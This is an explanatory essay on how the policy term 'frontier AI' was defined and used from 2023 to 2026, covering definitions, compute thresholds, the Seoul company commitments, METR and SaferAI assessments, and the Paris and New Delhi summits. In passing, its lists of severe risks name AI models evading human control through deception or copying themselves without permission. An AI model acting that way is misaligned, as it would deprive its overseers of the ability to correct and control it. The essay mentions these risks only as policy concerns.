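# What happened to the "frontier AI" category after the policy shifts of 2024 and 2025

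## What "frontier AI" meant in 2023

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It spread in 2023, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, when researchers, companies and governments wanted a name for a small group of models whose risks seemed to need separate treatment. These were severe risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or evading human control. There was no agreed definition. A group of researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies defined frontier AI by how dangerous a model might be, while the British government defined it by how a model compares with the best ones available. Lawmakers have since relied on a third measure, the amount of computation used in training.

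### Foundation models and training compute

Frontier AI is a subset of an older category, the foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined that term at Stanford University in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It covers any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence, so people don't need to label the data. Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which is a shorter second round of training on narrower material. The Stanford group's examples included BERT and GPT-3, which handle text, and CLIP, which links text with images. The group rejected "language model" as too narrow. "General-purpose model" came closer, but it hid the fact that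 such a model is unfinished and that other people build products on top of it.

This matters to regulators because a defect in a foundation model reaches the products built on it. If a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking software run on the same model, rules for banks or for hospitals cover each product separately but not the model they share. Much of the argument for a "frontier" category is that regulation should cover the model itself, at least for the strongest models.

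Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the term for the final training run only, excluding the experiments that led up to it. Developers often do not report the figure, so outsiders estimate it with methods like those in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

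Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 x 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). It marks the estimate as low-precision because it worked backwards from the training hardware and the length of the run. A computation of that size was enormous in 2023 but is modest now. The GPT-4 run took 90 to 100 days, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

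Policy writers care about compute because it correlates loosely with capability. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for its 2023 summit, explains that average performance across many tasks rises fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, but that nobody can reliably predict which particular new skills a larger model will gain. So compute is a decent guide to a model's overall capability, but a much weaker guide to whether it can do a specific dangerous thing.

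A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Epoch AI cites the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took about twice that amount.

### Danger as the test

In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the term its first detailed treatment as a target for regulation. The white paper had 24 authors, among them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim in it. They reserved the name frontier AI for "highly capable foundation models", and only for those that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They did not say exactly where "sufficient" begins, but they gave examples:

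- letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with minimal instruction from the user
- offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

The restriction to foundation models excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, such as a model built to search for toxic molecules. The reasoning was that harm from such a model is intended or at least foreseeable, so more targeted laws can deal with it, whereas the developer of a foundation model may not know what it can do.

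That ignorance also explains the word "could". Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks and bring in outside experts before release, so the duties have to start before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. They gave three reasons for not waiting. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, and users sometimes discover them only after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because people keep finding ways around them. Models can also spread quickly, so a regulator who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may be too late to control it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites.

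Because the definition covers models that "could" be dangerous, someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply to it. "Frontier AI Regulation" conceded this, and also that its wording was not precise enough for law. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities. They suggested putting this into practice by counting any model that uses more training compute than the models already deployed.

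"Frontier AI Regulation" tentatively suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a practical proxy for danger. That is nearly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and the paper said it might exceed what any developer had used by then. A threshold is simple and objective, and a developer can apply it to a planned model before training starts. It also falls mostly on companies that can afford to comply, since the compute alone would have cost close to $100 million or more. A regulator could presume that any foundation model above the threshold might be dangerous, or could exempt everything below it to reassure small and academic developers. The exemption would leave open how to treat models above the threshold.

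Those who proposed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP knew that a fixed number would become outdated as better algorithms got more capability from the same compute. The threshold still became the standard American figure, starting with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which applied it to "dual-use foundation models". The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

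### Comparison as the test

Companies and governments took up the word "frontier" within weeks. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice (Anthropic, 2023). On 7 September, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a statement to Parliament, a minister said the new name was meant to acknowledge the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

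The Forum's founders defined frontier models by capability rather than danger. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the company's copy of the joint announcement, defines them as large machine-learning models that can do many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this excludes every model already on the market, since no existing model can exceed the best existing model. The founders presumably meant the next generation, but they also required members to develop and deploy frontier models. On the strict reading, a company would meet that requirement only at the moment it released a model more capable than any before it.

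The British government avoided the problem by including the word "match" in its definition, which meant that the most advanced existing models counted as frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was an introduction for participants and the public to the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

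The summit was held to address the dangers of AI, mainly misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of human control, but officials did not use danger to define frontier AI. They listed dangerous narrow systems, such as models for bioengineering, separately on the agenda and left out "sub-frontier foundation models". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union then blurred this distinction by describing the frontier as including "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A toxic-molecule model that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded in July could therefore count as frontier AI by November.

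A comparative definition is easier to apply than a dangerous-capabilities one, because nobody has to show that a model might cause a disaster. But someone still has to say which models are the most advanced, and at what. The British government acknowledged that it was still working out where the frontier was.

GPT-4 was frontier AI by the UK government's definition but not, as Anderljung and colleagues saw it, by theirs. The government's discussion paper named the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI, and GPT-4 was one of the models underlying ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues were writing a few months earlier, when GPT-4 was already on the market. They judged that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their standard, though they thought the next generation might.

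A model can also drop out of the British category over time while still meeting the danger test. Once developers have released several better models, GPT-4 no longer matches the most advanced and leaves the British category, although GPT-4 itself hasn't changed. Under the danger test, a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon stays in the category however many better models follow, unless society's defences improve enough to counter the threat, a possibility that Anderljung and colleagues allowed for. A government worried about catastrophic misuse would want to keep watching that model, but a purely comparative definition gives it no reason to.

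### Three questions for later definitions

Differences like these are easy to miss when every document uses the term "frontier AI". A reader can find them by checking what is measured, who measures it, and what follows from being covered.

The 2023 texts define frontier AI by danger, relative capability or compute. Two definitions that use the same measure can still cover quite different sets of models, depending on whether the threshold is fixed or moves. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is fixed, so the number of models above it can only grow. Epoch AI also uses compute, but its database counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models.

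Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, but outsiders mostly do not. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Dangerous capabilities are even harder to check from outside. In *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the first progress report from the UK government's team, its chair Ian Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because otherwise there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework". He also wrote that when he arrived in June, the responsible department employed only one researcher in frontier AI. The team grew quickly, but its access to the companies' models depended on commitments from the companies.

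Anderljung and colleagues had proposed registration and reporting requirements for frontier AI, enforceable safety standards, and possibly a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. None of this was binding in Britain or at the Forum. The British definition set the agenda for a two-day meeting of around 100 participants. The resulting declaration assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but set no penalty for neglecting it. At the Forum, developing frontier AI was a condition of membership. Companies therefore had little reason in 2023 to dispute whether their models counted as frontier AI, and the loose wording of the early definitions went largely untested.

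## What companies promised about frontier AI at Seoul in May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies. The summit was the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier AI models, before the next summit in France in February 2025. The commitments included no penalty for companies that broke them.

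Three of the sixteen already had such a document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) traces the idea to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. Anthropic had worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks.

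### The definition and the duties

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that the companies adopted the British definition of 2023, including its "match or exceed" test, almost word for word. The 2023 version covered only models. The 2024 text adds "systems", which brings in the software around a model, such as tools that let it browse the web or run code. It also omits "today's" before "most advanced models", although the comparison presumably still moves as models improve. The companies accepted duties only for models and systems that meet this definition.

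The companies made eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes. Commitments I to V are about identifying and managing risks, VI is about accountability, and VII and VIII are about transparency.

The first four commitments contain most of the substance. A company must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close each model comes to them. It must explain how it will keep the risk within those thresholds, such as by changing how the model behaves or tightening security around its weights. It must also plan in advance for a model reaching a threshold. It can continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the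 company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a developer decides that none of its models should be able to guide a biology undergraduate through making a dangerous virus. It tests a new model before release and finds that it can, so it adds filters to block such requests and hires outsiders to try to get past them. If the filters hold, the developer can release the model; otherwise it has to hold the model back. If thieves could plausibly steal the weights, the model is too dangerous even to keep on the company's own servers, and the developer has to stop developing it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, called promises of this form "if-then commitments", a name that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses.

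Companies kept a lot of freedom in setting thresholds. They can base them on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where the model is used. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. But the commitments set no maximum number of deaths or amount of damage that a company may tolerate.

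The duty to stop development also depends on tests that are partly optional. Companies must assess a model before deployment, but they have to assess it before and during training only "as appropriate". A developer that waits until training is over to test a model cannot find out during training that it should stop.

The remaining commitments are looser. Companies promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk (V) and to assign staff and resources to this work (VI). They also promised to tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information (VII). They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home government. Finally, they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks (VIII), which a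 company could do by announcing that no outsiders are involved.

The signatories also affirmed current good practices, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), protecting unreleased weights from insiders and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

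### Who signed, and whose models count

Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian and Mistral AI is French. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are in Abu Dhabi. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. They were the chip designer NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

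DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign. But in December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made a domestic pledge that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged very similar to industry-led efforts elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues quote promises from the pledge to assess safety before releasing a model and to keep testing afterwards. They also cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

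Several of the twenty companies did not have a model among the best in the world. Under a strict reading of the definition, a company whose best model trails the leaders has no frontier model, so none of the duties to test and mitigate apply to it. The company has still promised to publish a framework, but that framework would not yet cover any of its models. As with the British definition, nobody is responsible for deciding which models are the most advanced, or at which tasks.

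Cohere, Naver and G42 all published frameworks without waiting for a ruling on whether their models counted as frontier AI. METR has since drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, which matters most when a trailing company reaches a dangerous level that the leaders passed some time ago. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous capability. If another developer reached the same level two years later, when the best models were far ahead, its model would fall outside the Seoul commitments.

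### What governments promised

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union matched the companies' promise by signing the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

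The ministers used the term "frontier AI" without defining it or mentioning training compute, but they were fairly specific about the dangers. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

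Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe". The companies had agreed that their own thresholds should align with international agreements to which their home governments are party, so a threshold agreed by governments would have put some limit on how lenient a company could be.

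The governments' wording was weak. The ministers recorded an "ambition" to develop "proposals for consideration" but did not agree to a threshold. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' commitments. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, so companies had only their own.

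Individual governments could also have influenced those thresholds. The UK government announced in a press release that developers "will take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes" when setting them. The companies signed a softer commitment that thresholds "should" have input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate".

### Who delivered

Earlier pledges gave reason to doubt that the companies would follow through. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges that found companies did best on measures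 such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, which had not yet signed. Most of the others published theirs in early 2025, around the deadline. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from soon after the Paris summit listed eleven published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and one from Magic, although xAI's was still a draft.

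Seven signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as the kind of framework the companies had promised. NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the summit. NVIDIA published a framework later in 2025, but the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the other six as missing.

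This explains why researchers give different totals for how many of the twenty companies failed to deliver. Zhang and colleagues count eight because they include IBM and Samsung. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only the six that published nothing. The three Chinese signatories and France's Mistral AI failed to deliver by both counts.

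Some published frameworks leave out parts of what the companies promised. In the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three, so fewer than a third of the signatories had written the core of the Seoul promise into a framework.

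| Position in December 2025, by METR's counts | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

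METR's counts record only whether an element is present, not how good it is. METR also helped invent this kind of policy, so it has some stake in the idea.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, was harsher. It graded the original sixteen signatories against the promise, using the 10 February 2025 deadline, and found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of it. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, both of which had published something. Meta has all three elements in METR's later count, so whether a company passes can depend on how strictly the checker reads the promise. Midas also found vague thresholds among the companies that had delivered.

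The most detailed assessment comes from Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the company's framework.

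A score of 18% measures how well a company's written framework meets the benchmark's criteria, not the share of its promises that it kept. Stelling and colleagues took those criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. Because they scored documents, a careful company that writes little down would do badly. They estimate that a framework combining the best practice found on each criterion would score 54%, which is a better guide to what is realistic.

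Some of their detailed findings do relate directly to the Seoul commitments. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. They also found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, although the signatories had promised to publish their reasons for any change.

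I'd put the effect of the deadline somewhere between success and failure.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that more than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025. Most of those appeared within weeks of the Paris summit. Some companies might have written one anyway, but the timing suggests that a public deadline helped, though it had no visible effect on the six companies that did not publish a framework.

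### Who decides what is intolerable

A Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It can be lenient with itself at each step, and the temptation is greatest when a finished model is ready to sell. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much a model must add to a user's abilities for the uplift to count as meaningful. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold this vague, which makes leniency hard to detect.

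As Stelling and colleagues point out, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let each company take account of what its competitors are doing. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had built equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little risk once the first exists. But the Seoul commitments contain no exception for a competitor's bad behaviour, and if every company reasoned this way, standards would fall to those of the least careful company.

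Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a published promise, even a weak one. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues could document all of this because xAI had put its intentions in writing, but nobody could make the company keep to them.

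The second part of the reply is that lawmakers can turn voluntary promises into legal duties. Karnofsky had argued that such commitments could serve as prototypes for later regulation. This was already happening before the Paris deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* pointed out in January 2025 that the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would commit signatories to adopt a safety framework and share it with regulators. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

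Legal force matters because a company can abandon a voluntary promise that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had the best grade from Midas and the top score from Stelling and colleagues, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on.

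The new rules only partly answer the original objection. California's law refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so the developer still chooses them. The EU's code is somewhat stricter because a company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, but the company still decides where each tier begins.

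## How the Paris and New Delhi summits used the term

The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, nine months after Seoul, and ended with a joint statement by governments that does not use the word "frontier". At the New Delhi summit a year later, the word appeared again in the title of a set of company pledges, but those pledges concern usage statistics and language testing rather than severe risks. In the meantime Britain, whose government had first made the term official, renamed its testing institute and kept postponing a promised law on the most powerful models.

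### What the Paris statement left out

France and India jointly chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its main product was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a short, non-binding text on civil uses of AI. The table compares it with the texts governments signed at the two earlier summits.

| | Bletchley declaration (2023) | Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) |
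|---|---|---|---|
| Models singled out | Frontier AI, including some narrow models | Frontier AI, without a definition | None |
| Severe risks named | Misuse and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | None |
| Next step on severe risks | Policies based on risk | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | None |

The only risks the Paris signatories named were to "information integrity", meaning roughly how far people can trust what they read and see. They used the word "safe" twice, but only in lists of qualities they wanted from AI in general, alongside "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy".

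The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Companies' safety frameworks and ministers' proposals on thresholds were due by Paris, but the statement contains no count of the frameworks, no proposals and no later date for them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that the summit's emphasis on benefits raised questions about the future of the companies' commitments.

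Governments in Paris agreed instead on six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. They announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", through which its founding members would share data, computing power, money and expertise. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the head of the International Energy Agency said would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. A network of observatories would study the job market. None of these measures depends on how capable a model is, so the drafters did not need a frontier category.

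### Who signed, and why two governments did not

A copy of the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India, Japan and South Korea, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's article counts 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories of all kinds. By any of these counts, about twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported.

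Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest account of the American position in his speech on the summit's second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The statement's vocabulary may have been another obstacle. *Leaked*, a Transformer article from the week before the summit, had already questioned whether the Trump administration would sign a text so focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

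Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". This suggests that Britain wanted more discussion of dangerous uses of AI, whereas Vance wanted other governments to worry less about them.

Neither objection changed the text. The draft that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January, matches the final version almost word for word. By the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, every EU delegation had voted to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

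### Was the earlier agenda too narrow?

The hosts had prepared a wider agenda through a working group on governance, chaired by Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. The group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier explained that the group had mapped the field with "a broad lens", which covered technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as safety frameworks.

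There is a good case for this. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, and their governments have little say over the companies that do. Senegal, which signed in Paris but not at Bletchley, cannot realistically set a threshold for OpenAI, but it can decide how its hospitals buy AI tools, whether its universities get access to computing power and how its schools prepare people for a changing job market. At a summit about frontier risk, such a country can do little more than listen. The harms it is likely to see first also come from widely used ordinary models, which a frontier category excludes by design.

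Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for the French government, went further, dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and saying there was "no evidence" for them. This argument is much weaker than the one about breadth. Researchers disagreed about how likely such risks were, but the first full International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit, had reviewed the evidence on misuse and loss of control at length.

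The critics' best point is that governments did not keep the promise made at Seoul, where ministers had committed in writing to a task with Paris as the target date. If the work had proved too hard, the governments could have published what they had, or explained the difficulty and set a new date. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "a wasted opportunity" to build on the two earlier summits. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that he found nothing concrete in it on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. He thought signing would not be in the new American administration's interests and that Britain should consider refusing if the Americans did.

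Some critics doubted that the wider agenda would achieve much even toward its own goals. Transformer pointed out that the statement responded to AI's effects on energy and workers mostly by setting up observatories, which gather information but don't change anything by themselves. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that had consulted the public before the summit, was more positive, calling the energy observatory an "important step forward", but he also asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

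The hosts' argument is a convincing reason to add subjects to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds had to go, since work on them would not have prevented anyone from building an energy observatory. Critics sometimes overstate the loss, though. The Seoul ministers had agreed only to aim for proposals, and with an American administration opposed to new rules, governments would probably not have agreed on thresholds in February 2025 whatever the French had written. They did lose a shared deadline for producing a draft.

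### Britain renames its institute and delays its bill

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The team had begun as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and this was its fourth name in under two years. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

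Most of the institute's work stayed close to the 2023 idea of frontier AI, although the new name can look like a retreat from the Bletchley agenda. Weapons and cyber attacks were two of the four dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had used to explain the term. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Fraud fits the 2023 idea less well, since a criminal can commit it with a model far less capable than the leading ones.

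The government's examples did not include loss of control, but the institute continued to study it and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The institute also kept using the word "frontier", for example in the title of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

The promised law has not appeared, and the UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November, Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements on model testing legally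 binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and by June they were planning a broader one that would also cover copyright.

A bill would have forced the British government to settle who decides which models are the most powerful, which its 2023 definition left open. Without a law, "frontier AI" in Britain describes what a government institute studies. The term imposes no obligations on companies, and the institute still needs their agreement to access unreleased models.

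### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI developers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives their titles as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

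Under the usage pledge, companies publish statistics about what people do with their AI products. Kumar (2026) explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that the figures come from anonymised and aggregated data, and that companies can release them directly or through international collaborations. A developer might report what share of its chatbot's conversations in each country concerns programming or legal work. Governments want these figures so they can plan for changes in jobs and skills. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, adds that companies are to publish by the next summit.

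The pledge changes little for companies that were already publishing usage data. Anthropic had published usage figures in its Economic Index since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025. The pledge could still matter if it leads other companies to publish data, or if it leads companies to measure usage in comparable ways. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* argues for such standardised monitoring so that outsiders can test claims about AI's effects.

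The language pledge commits companies to work together on testing AI systems across more languages and cultures. Kumar describes flexible tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for languages and regions that existing tests neglect. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the pledge the first commitment of its kind. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

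Translation alone does not fill this gap. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries. An English health test translated into an Indian language may contain no questions about the symptoms and treatment that Indian users ask about. They therefore want local experts to help write the tests and researchers independent of the companies to run some of them. They warn that the pledge could otherwise turn into box-checking.

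Neither pledge has an enforcement mechanism. According to The Asia Group, companies will probably report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary G7 scheme in which developers describe their own practices.

### "Frontier" as the name of a group of companies

The Asia Group lists eleven participants. Seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Vaishnaw introduced them as "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He used "frontier" for the big international developers and a separate phrase for the Indian ones, although all eleven made the same pledges.

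The Seoul duties to test models and mitigate risks apply only to frontier models. The New Delhi pledges apply to every organisation that joined, and a company can carry them out without knowing whether any of its models counts as frontier AI. Sarvam launched two language models at the summit. The larger one has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and supports 22 Indian languages. Sarvam's pledges are the same whether or not that model counts as frontier AI.

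As Vaishnaw presented them, the pledges also do not depend on how dangerous a model is. A company could keep both New Delhi pledges by publishing usage statistics and testing its model in forty languages, and still release a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. That release would break the Seoul commitments if the model was among the most advanced and the help crossed a threshold the company had set. Conversely, a company with a harmless model would break the New Delhi pledges by withholding its usage data.

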